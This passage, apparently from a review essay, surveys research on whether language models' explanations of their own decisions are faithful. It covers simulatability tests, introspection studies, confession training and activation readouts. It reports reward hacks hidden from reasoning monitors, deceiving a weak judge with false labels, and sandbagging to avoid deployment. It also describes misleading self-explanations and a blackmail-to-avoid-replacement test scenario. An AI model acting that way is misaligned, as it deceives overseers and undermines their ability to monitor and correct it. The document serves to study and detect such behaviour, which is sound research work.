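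They tested that more directly with a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light. They gave the models five replacement reasons, including one to brake for a red light and others to turn left or right. Alpamayo-1.5's path didn't respond to any of them, even when the researchers hid both the images and the car's past motion. OpenREAD, another driving model, responded to them only when the researchers hid the images.

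Chembu and colleagues' result for Alpamayo-1.5 conflicts with those of Manalu and colleagues and of Nguyen and colleagues, who both found that changing the text's meaning changed the model's path. Those two results deserve more weight because they come from many scenes or repeated trials, while Chembu and colleagues used a single scene. It is also odd that the text had no effect even with everything else hidden, and a fault that kept the new text from reaching the path decoder would produce the same result. "In parallel" accurately describes OmniDrive's design, but Alpamayo's decoder does read values computed from the text.

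Designers have practical reasons to let a path depend on more than words. Tang and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, reviewed 171 papers and found that written reasoning is the easiest kind for people to inspect but describes distances and motion only indirectly. For example, the words "rubbish bin" and "stalled car" have little in common, though a driver has to steer around both objects. Writing also takes time. In one study they cite, a model took 6.58 seconds with written reasoning and 4.46 seconds when a few internal vectors replaced it, and it scored slightly higher without the text. Some developers therefore use written reasoning in training and shorten it or leave it out on the road.

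Tang and colleagues don't think a loose connection is good enough, and they say the most important question for these models is whether reasoning affects action. They suggest that future systems may need a compact internal representation to control the car and a separate, faithful text for people who monitor it. If the text doesn't feed into the controls, editing it won't change the path, so the developer would need another way to show that the text reports what the controls use.

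## Self-explanations tested by prediction and by shared mechanism

When a language model explains a decision it has already made, editing the explanation can't change the decision. The explanation may still be true, as in the version of the loan system where one risk estimate produces both the refusal and the printed reason. To check this kind of explanation, some researchers test whether it helps a reader predict what the model will decide in similar cases. Others look inside the model to find out whether the explanation and the decision come from the same internal state.

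### Predicting the next decision

Suppose a model judges that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the main reason. A reader who believes this will expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. If the model gives the same answer, the explanation has misled the reader.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used this idea to test 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Six of their seven datasets contain records of individual people. The models had to judge, for example, whether a patient has diabetes, whether an employee will soon quit, or whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The seventh contains dilemmas about whom a car should spare. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of similar questions from each dataset. In the six sets of records, the two people in a pair differed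 in at most two features. Using existing records kept the pairs realistic, whereas an earlier method that edits questions produced medically inconsistent patients when the researchers applied it to the breast cancer data.

Another language model, the *predictor*, received the first question, the tested model's answer and the second question. It predicted the tested model's answer to the second question once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the results over five predictors and calculated the *normalised simulatability gain*:

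gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanation removed 30% of the errors. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest model had the lowest gain, but Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, had the highest, so beyond a modest level of capability, a more capable model doesn't necessarily explain itself better. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, so they were still wrong on about one pair in six. Some errors are unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But for Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have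 had a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that Mayne and colleagues measured.

They also found that the Qwen models' explanations helped the predictors more than the models' chains of thought, which were about five times as long. A short explanation may therefore be more useful than the full chain of thought for predicting what a model will do next.

Part of the gain comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect a new answer too readily when the question changes. When the tested model's answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B as a predictor wrongly expected a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it. Mayne and colleagues rightly count this as a benefit of the explanations, but a text that merely made the first answer look well founded could have the same effect, even if the reasons in it were false.

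Models that were better predictors had less of this habit and gained less from the explanations. Gemini 3 Flash went from 79.4% to 84.2%, while Qwen3-32B went from 65.0% to 76.9%. The gain therefore depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and all the readers here were language models.

### Explanations from another model

Mayne and colleagues tested whether any sensible explanation would help as much by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain in each case, averaged over the top three models in each family.

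| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the model's own explanation was more useful, even when the other model was stronger. But the other model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the gain. If predictors are right about 72% of the time without an explanation, the largest difference in the table is only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. So most of the value of a self-explanation comes from what another capable model would also have written about the case.

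One pair of employees illustrates the remaining part. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the first employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited the employee's short time at the company, and Sonnet cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The second employee had been there longer and had more education, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors were right when they had the model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

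Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have *privileged access*, meaning they can use information about themselves that an outside observer doesn't have. The advantage can't come only from rereading private reasoning, because the Gemma models don't write any and still had an advantage, though theirs was the smallest.

However, the outsider in this comparison had explained its own answer, which happened to match the tested model's, and had seen none of the tested model's other decisions. By contrast, the human observers who tried to work out how someone chose between homes saw all 100 of that person's choices. An outsider who had studied a few dozen of GPT-5.2's judgements about employees might also have noticed that it relies on time at the company. The experiment shows that a model's explanation contains some information about that particular model, but it doesn't show that only that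 model could have supplied it.

### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors get the second answer wrong after reading it. Across the ten models they list results for, the share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, with GPT-5.2 at 7.7%. Some of these explanations may have been unhelpful rather than misleading, because the count includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway.

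In one of the dilemmas, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The stated principle requires the car to continue in both cases, but the model spared the women both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

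Explanations helped least on these dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diabetes. The gain was negative for all four Gemma models, and for Gemma 3 12B it was −30.4%, so a reader would have predicted its moral choices better by ignoring its explanations.

On the income questions, explanations were 1.6 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education as when they didn't, while differences in race, sex or age had almost no effect. These results don't support the idea that models generally hide their use of sensitive characteristics. Mayne and colleagues think most failures occur because it is difficult to describe how the model uses relevant information.

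The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations of high-confidence answers raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points, compared with 4.5 points for low-confidence answers. But the high-confidence answers were correct only 57% of the time, compared with 68% for the low-confidence answers.

### Why a good prediction isn't enough

An explanation can help a reader predict a model's decisions without describing how the model makes them. Suppose a lender's model refuses people because of their postcode but always gives low income as the reason. Because income and postcode are correlated, a reader who expects the model to refuse people with low incomes will often be right. Comparing two applicants who differ only in income would expose the false reason, but comparing two who also differ in postcode might not. Existing records allow realistic comparisons, but they also contain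 such correlations.

An explanation may name the right factor only by luck, as when the loan system that prints "income too low" after every refusal happens to refuse someone for low income. This matters because explanations from other models were nearly as useful for prediction as the tested model's own, although they can't have come from the state that produced its answer.

### Preferences nobody could guess

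One way to rule out general knowledge is to give a model preferences that nobody could guess. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two older OpenAI models. They invented 100 choosers, such as Macbeth choosing a flat and Thor choosing a refrigerator. Each chooser had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options. Macbeth might weight ceiling height at 80 and floor area at −60, so he would favour small flats with high ceilings. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices for each chooser, without including the weights in the training examples.

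The researchers then had each model make 50 new choices for each chooser and estimated the weights that best fit those choices. These weights correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the models had learned the preferences well. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine choosing as Macbeth and to report only how heavily they weighted each attribute.

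The weights the models reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they were using. For the original models, which had never seen the choices, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats explains very little of the accuracy. The trained models also couldn't have inferred the weights from their own recent choices, because those weren't in the conversation, whereas people who report their preferences after making 100 choices can infer them that way.

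Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

These results show that the reports contain information about what the models learned, but not how that information reached the reports. Plunkett and colleagues say they are agnostic about whether the models introspect. Training on Macbeth's choices might have changed the weights that drive the choices and separately stored a description of Macbeth as someone who likes high ceilings. A report based on that description would be accurate, but it wouldn't be *grounded*, because the choices could later change while the description stayed the same.

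### Choices first, reports later

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models to examine the mechanism. They trained Qwen3-32B on the choices of 100 characters. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the training never included reports. So for part of the training, the model had preferences that guided its choices but couldn't describe them accurately.

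Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report their new preferences. Those with 4 and 8 billion weights even tended to report the opposite of the preferences they used, and Atkinson and colleagues can't fully explain why. Of the Gemma 4 models they tested, only the one with 31 billion weights learned both to choose and to report accurately, and its reports didn't lag behind its choices.

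The early failure in Qwen3-32B also depended on how the researchers asked. When they let the model reason in writing before it reported its weights, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training. Perhaps the written reasoning let the model work through some imagined choices first, but the result comes from a single training run.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the delay has to do with where the network stores the preferences. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so a preference that enters at a late layer can still affect which option the model picks but may arrive too late for the layers that would put it into words. When the researchers removed the effects of training from successive layers, they found the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier in the accurate reporter than in the inaccurate one.

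They then tested this idea by controlling which layers training could change. When it could change all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the model couldn't report its preferences accurately. When only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers could change, its reports became much more accurate. When only later layers could change, its reports were unrelated to its choices or opposite to them. The improvement therefore depended on which layers were trained, not just how many. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two finished models because the researchers chose which layers to train.

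### Do the choice and the report use the same parts?

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to identify accurate reporters without checking their reports. They used *attribution patching*, which estimates how much each part of a network contributes to an output by calculating how sensitive the output is to a small change in that part. This method is approximate but much faster than switching off each part in turn, which would measure the contributions directly but take a very large number of runs.

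They calculated one list of scores for the choice and another for the numbers in the report, then compared the two using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the lists have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose three parts of a network score 4, 1 and 0 for the choice. If they score 3, 0 and 1 for the report, the similarity is 12 ÷ (√17 × √10), or about 0.92. If they score 0, 1 and 4, it is 1 ÷ 17, or about 0.06.

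The main test used 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one started from the early version of Qwen3-32B and the other from the late version. All 64 models made good choices, but only those that started from the late version gave accurate reports. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models with accurate reports and 0.08 for the rest.

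The report depended most on layer 38 of the network's 64 layers in both accurate and inaccurate reporters. The choice also depended most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers checked the scores by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

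This test doesn't require anyone to understand a report, so it could in principle work on reports that are too long to read or that describe behaviour too rare to observe. For now it can only distinguish groups of reporters, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate ones overlap. The difference in similarity could also come from something else that changed between the early and late versions, because every accurate reporter started from the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version. A comparison of 100 characters within a single model avoids this problem, but it found a correlation of only 0.197 between similarity and accuracy.

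Atkinson and colleagues seem to go too far in describing high similarity as sufficient evidence that a report is accurate. The score shows which parts the choice and the report share, not whether the report describes them correctly. A model could draw on the right preference and report its opposite. The smaller Qwen models would be good ones to check for this, since their reports tended to be backwards. A report can also be accurate when similarity is low. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model that produces such a report may be a correct confabulator, which gets the right answer by a process unconnected to its choice.

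### Training models to explain themselves

If a model has special access to its own workings, it should learn to explain itself better than another model can learn to explain it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, using multiple-choice questions that ended in a hint such as "Hint: A". They recorded how Qwen3-8B's answers changed when they removed the hint. Then they trained a copy of Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of about the same size to predict these changes.

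On new questions, the Qwen copy predicted the exact outcome 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. Without training, Qwen did so 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. In another task, the researchers altered Qwen's activations and trained the models to predict the effect on its output. The Qwen copy was right 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%.

Training a model on explanations can change its other behaviour, so it might learn to describe decisions that it no longer makes. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by training Qwen3-8B on a fixed set of explanations of its original behaviour, with a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour. The model still drifted somewhat, but when the old and new behaviour required different explanations, its explanation fitted the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82%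 for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the original behaviour better.

The training explanations didn't have to describe the model being trained. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama's behaviour, although the two models behaved the same way in only 53% of cases. Qwen's explanations still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

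The researchers also checked that the new behaviour wasn't just easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen to explain the changed model, and it was right 78.5% of the time, about ten points less than when the changed model explained itself. In another experiment, they taught a model arbitrary answers to questions about invented science, without any explanations for those questions. In 90.5% of cases, the model then correctly predicted how removing a hint would affect its answer.

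To look for a shared mechanism, Guo and colleagues copied activations from one prompt into another and measured how far the model's answer and its explanation shifted. Explanation training with the penalty raised the correlation between the two shifts, across the places where they copied activations, from 0.20 in the untrained model to 0.89. Training without the penalty raised it to 0.53.

This evidence has gaps. The researchers found the correlation in only one direction of copying when they measured shifts in the answer the model would give *without* the hint, which is the answer it has to report. The models also stopped tracking their own behaviour when training could make only limited changes to them. Each model learned to explain just one kind of decision.

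### Access to oneself, or just a familiar format?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that such results don't establish introspection in the strong sense the word suggests. They set two conditions. The report must depend on internal states in a way that can't be recovered from the input alone, which is their version of privileged access. The model must also represent something *about* those states, not just use them, which they call *second-order computation*. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number became too large could be right every time without any representation of its own processing.

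Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that seemed to demonstrate introspection. In one type of experiment, models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have calculated from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that received only the input text predicted the labels as well as the models did, or better. When Singh and colleagues made the labels arbitrary, so that the meaning of the text no longer helped, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label.

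In another kind of experiment, researchers insert a concept into a model's activations and ask whether it detects an injected thought. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported one, but they also did so when the prompt told them they were obsessed with something. When Singh and colleagues added an answer option for prompt manipulation, neither model could reliably distinguish it from a change to its activations. The models may therefore have been detecting only that something was unusual.

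Singh and colleagues offer another explanation for the results of Li and colleagues, though they didn't rerun the experiments. A model's own activations are already in a format that it can process, while another model has to learn to translate them. A model would then be better at explaining itself simply because of how networks are built.

Some of Li and colleagues' results fit this well. In one task, models had to describe what various directions in Llama-3.1-8B's activations stood for. A trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, and the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers gave it a way to translate the smaller model's activations into its own format. Translation left a wider gap on a harder version of the task, where it raised the larger model's score from 12.6 to 33.8, while the smaller model's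 trained copy scored 49.7.

Format can't explain the hint results so easily, because Qwen and Llama both received only the text of the question. A more likely explanation is *self-simulation*, in which the model works out what it would answer without the hint and reports that answer. Singh and colleagues discuss this idea in connection with an earlier study of models predicting their own behaviour. Self-simulation would also explain why the models in Guo and colleagues' experiments kept up with their own changes, since a model that runs its current decision process will get its current answer. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation gives a model privileged access, but it doesn't require the model to represent its own states.

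They view Plunkett and colleagues' experiment more favourably and consider it the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. They point out that training on reports also improved the models' reports of their existing preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 for one model and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the other. But they note that the reports could come from stored knowledge about the preferences. The researchers measured the weights from the model's choices, so an outsider allowed to collect those choices could also estimate them.

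Researchers could use two copies of one model to help test whether a model's advantage in reading its own activations comes from special access or from a familiar format. They would train the copies on different random preferences, then have each copy read activations from both and report the preferences behind them. If a copy reads the other's activations as accurately as its own, its advantage over unrelated models comes from the shared format. If it reads its own much more accurately, format isn't the whole explanation.

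Another experiment could test whether a model explains a past decision by simulating it again or by accessing what happened. Researchers could strengthen the model's preference for high ceilings while it makes a single choice, undo the change, and then ask what influenced that choice. The model would report its usual preference if it simulated the decision again, and the stronger one if it had access to what happened. Researchers could put the same question to a second model that saw only the conversation, to measure how much anyone could infer from the choice.

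Neither experiment would settle whether the model represents its own states as such. To show that it does, Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate monitoring process whose signal follows the state itself, not a cue that usually accompanies it. The model should also use this signal for other purposes, such as expressing doubt. This requirement is compatible with Atkinson and colleagues' search for parts that the choice and the report share, because a separate process could still take the same stored preference as its input.

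Someone checking why a model refused a loan needs a report that would have been different if the cause had been different. A model might provide that through a shared preference or through self-simulation, so the person checking doesn't need to settle this dispute. But self-simulation will give the wrong reason if the refusal depended on something temporary, such as a misleading document that is no longer in the conversation, because the model runs the decision again without it.

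## Channels trained to report: confessions and readouts of activations

Developers usually train a model to give good answers, and any account it gives of those answers is a by-product. If they also reward the account itself, training will change it in whatever way earns more reward, so its value as evidence depends on what the reward measures.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to report on its own answers. After answering a request, the model receives a further message and writes a *confession*, a report on how well the answer followed instructions. The confession lists everything the answer should have done, including things the user didn't spell out, assesses whether the answer did each of them, and notes any doubts or difficult decisions. A judge model scores the confession for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the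 reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns a second one for the admission.

OpenAI trained a version of its reasoning model GPT-5 Thinking in this way, then tested it on unfamiliar tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as making up facts or exploiting flaws in how a task is graded (*reward hacking*). In one example, the user wanted a letter from a famous chef who is trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" but did not get the counts right. In its confession, it admitted that the answer had failed this instruction despite the labels.

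Averaged over the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in only 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model did nothing wrong, so the share of misbehaviour left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaves. The share is 8.8% if it misbehaves half the time and 44% if it misbehaves a tenth of the time. At the lower rate, a confession reporting no misbehaviour would reduce the probability that the model had misbehaved only from 10% to 4.7%, even if the model never confessed to something it hadn't done.

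### Why admitting might pay

The judge can be fooled, so a model might learn to lie to it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they and others at OpenAI expect honesty to win anyway. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a proper solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance. Training will favour the cheat. Afterwards the model can admit the cheat or deny it, and with the same reward for every confession the judge accepts,

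honesty pays if: chance that the judge accepts a true confession > chance that it accepts a false one

Even if a denial fools the judge half the time, the model earns more reward by admitting that it cheated, as long as the judge accepts the admission more than half the time. This should be easy when the model has cheated on purpose, because it can point to the line of code that cheats and the judge has to check only that line.

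OpenAI tested this idea on tasks like the chef's letter, using a weak judge that was bad at counting words to score both answers and confessions. During training, the model learned to fool the judge with false labels, and the judge detected fewer of the failures. But the confessions became more accurate even though the same judge scored them, and by the end the model admitted almost every failure.

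Confessions about reasons are harder to check than confessions about word counts, which anyone can verify by counting. If a loan model refuses an applicant because of their postcode and confesses this, the judge has only a low income, a postcode and a refusal to go on, and can't tell whether the income or the postcode mattered. A judge that rates income as the more plausible reason would reward the model for falsely citing income. The training works without labels showing whether the model really broke a rule, which OpenAI presents as an advantage, but this means the reward measures only whether the judge accepts the confession.

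One result in the follow-up by Barak and colleagues fits this concern. They compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training generally made it more likely to say that it had failed an instruction because of the misbehaviour, rather than that it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened. The exception was a test that gave the model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose, because the prompt said it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model seemed to confess less well on this test. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to stay below the threshold.

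Barak and colleagues also gave confessions to monitors in the tests that Guan and colleagues had designed for written reasoning. When the monitor had to detect the influence of something like a hint, it often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Confessions concern broken rules, and following a hint may not break one. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. However, confessions still worked when the model had written no chain of thought.

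### More honest or more thorough?

A researcher at Anthropic who had worked on similar training objected that OpenAI's tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but no clear reason to lie about it afterwards. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without the training. OpenAI's team had found no deliberate omissions in the inaccurate confessions, either before or after training. The inaccuracies came from ambiguous instructions or errors the model hadn't noticed. So the training may have made the confessions more thorough without making the model more honest.

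OpenAI's researchers agreed that they hadn't chosen the tests to provoke dishonest confessions, but replied that the confessions had still improved. They also said the model hadn't simply learned to please one judge, because the judge in the tests had different instructions from the one in training. They pointed as well to the experiment with the weak judge, where the model learned to deceive the judge in its answers, though nobody had trained it to, and still learned to admit the deception.

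This is the best evidence that confession training teaches honesty, but OpenAI hadn't run a control without the reward for confessing. Its researchers expected that without it, confessions would stay about as accurate as they were at the start. The Anthropic researcher thought they might improve anyway as the model became familiar with the trick.

Anthropic tested models that had a reason to lie, some of them trained to lie about particular facts. Training on honest self-reports about other matters raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Anthropic also tried reserving a marked block of text for honest statements, which is close to OpenAI's separate confession, but the marked block worked no better than training the model to be honest in general.

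A small reproduction with open models suggests that many false confessions come from models not checking their answers. When the models had to number every word before confessing, most of the wrong confessions about word counts disappeared. In the same project, Qwen3-8B still confessed honestly when told in the prompt that failed answers would count against it, but not when ordered to claim full compliance.

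If a model writes its confession by rereading and checking its answer, any careful reader could have written the same one. Barak and colleagues note that a confessing model can also draw on the activations it had while answering, which an outside monitor can't do. They would like to know whether models confess more accurately about their own answers than about another model's. Until someone makes this comparison, a confession is a useful list of broken rules, but nobody knows how much it adds to what a reader could learn from the answer alone.

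### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Google accidentally did almost the opposite of confession training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then reduce the penalty by writing less about shortcuts while still taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty reached the model's reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any production model. During training, hacking-related words became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable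 run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate, so the penalty was probably the cause.

A developer who tracked only the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. The absence of any mention of hacking also became weaker evidence of good behaviour. At the start, the reasoning was at most 8.9 times as likely to leave out hacking when the model hadn't hacked as when it had (1 ÷ 0.112), and by the end at most 2.7 times as likely. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks, so it remained useful to a monitor, but more might have gone unmentioned in a longer run.

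A penalty can have this effect even if developers don't intend it to target hacking. They often add a *Kullback–Leibler penalty*, which discourages a model from writing text it would have been unlikely to write before training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with this penalty learned to hack while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem properly. A likely explanation is that the original model seldom wrote about cheating, so reasoning that disclosed the cheating received a larger penalty than reasoning that sounded normal.

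OpenAI's method avoids this pressure because an admission can't reduce the reward for the answer. That protection could disappear if a developer later used the confessions to decide which behaviour to punish.

### Turning an activation into text

Researchers can also train a separate system to put a model's activations into words, without using the model's own account. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this for several of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They start with two copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the *verbalizer*, takes in a single activation, which is a list of numbers, and writes a few short passages about it. The other, the *reconstructor*, is trained to rebuild the activation from this text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must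 have carried much of the original's information.

Their measure of success is

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and rebuilding from the text gives an error of 3, the share recovered is 0.7. The finished systems for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

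Training teaches the reconstructor to reduce the error and rewards the verbalizer more when the error is smaller. Neither objective requires readable English. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising, as if the two copies were using a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a passage. This step alone brought the share recovered to about 0.3 to 0.4. In the main training, they added a Kullback–Leibler penalty to keep the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those summaries.

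They then looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered text, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The text nevertheless contains many false statements. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Such errors were about as common at the end of training as at the beginning. Statements were more often true when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred across neighbouring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the text for recurring themes and use other methods to check what they find.

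Readouts of activations have led researchers to real causes of a model's behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. The readouts mentioned Russian well before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka, its first plausible hint of Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

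In another case, the researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. The model used the tool but reported 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The readouts suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that answer, and tracing the computation by a separate method supported this.

### Editing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the readouts by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line ending in "rabbit". The readout at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

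They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the readout, along with related words, so that "carrot" became "cheese" and "habit" became "house". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations. The difference between them, Δ, represents the edit. The researchers added it to the model's real activation h at the line break:

new h = h + α × (length of h) × Δ ÷ (length of Δ)

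where α sets the strength of the change. When α was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited text didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It did so consistently in Claude 3.5 Haiku, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

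Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change might have made the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had been planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the readout so that it described a penalty for even numbers instead of a reward, and added the resulting difference to the activation where the formula ended. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the activation had less effect. The edit didn't contain the answer, so it must have worked through something that influences the choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

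### Picking out a state without describing it

Anthropic's public announcement of natural language autoencoders presents the method as a way to understand what Claude "thinks but doesn't say". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score can't support such a claim. In their example, a readout describes a state as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model as deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, so the statement about softening bad news could be missing or false without affecting the score. If the statement does affect the score, that is because it changes how close the rebuilt activation is to the original, which it can do whether or not it is true.

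Similarly, a clerk may be able to find the right loan file from the description "the applicant with the red folder", but that description doesn't explain why the loan was refused. Adding "who was refused for low income" might help the clerk find the file even if the real reason was the applicant's postcode.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the score favours truth. Deleting a true statement from a readout generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld answer that the deleted statements were all about the text the model had read, so the test doesn't cover statements about what the model was doing with it. False statements on a related topic also helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness. They add that if the score favoured truth, false statements should have become rarer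 during training, and they didn't.

Šekrst and Geld are right about the score, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good score as proof either. It is harder to say whether the edits provide the evidence that the score doesn't. Šekrst and Geld accept that the rabbit and reward edits moved the activation and that this changed the model's behaviour. But they say the test came from watching this behaviour, and the score contributed nothing to it. They also point out that the edit might work like a new instruction. An activation carrying the message that even numbers are penalised could push the model towards odd numbers, even if the original activation never encoded a belief about rewards.

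If an engineer inserts "income is high" into the loan model's internal state, the model may approve an applicant whom it had refused because of their postcode. The edit shows that information about income *can* change the decision, but not that income caused the original refusal. Šekrst and Geld suggest checking statements in a readout by editing them and steering the model with the difference, but this check has the same weakness.

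A better test would also edit statements known to be false. The readout for the couplet included a line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer, which wasn't in the prompt. Researchers could change the white jacket to a black umbrella and add the difference with the same strength. If umbrellas then appeared in the poem about as often as mice had, a successful edit would be only weak evidence that the original statement was true. It would be much stronger evidence if only edits to true statements worked.

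The dispute matters most when there is no known answer to check against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues want to know when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't write this down, because it might then behave better than it would in real use. In one test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its reasoning didn't mention a test, but a readout of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

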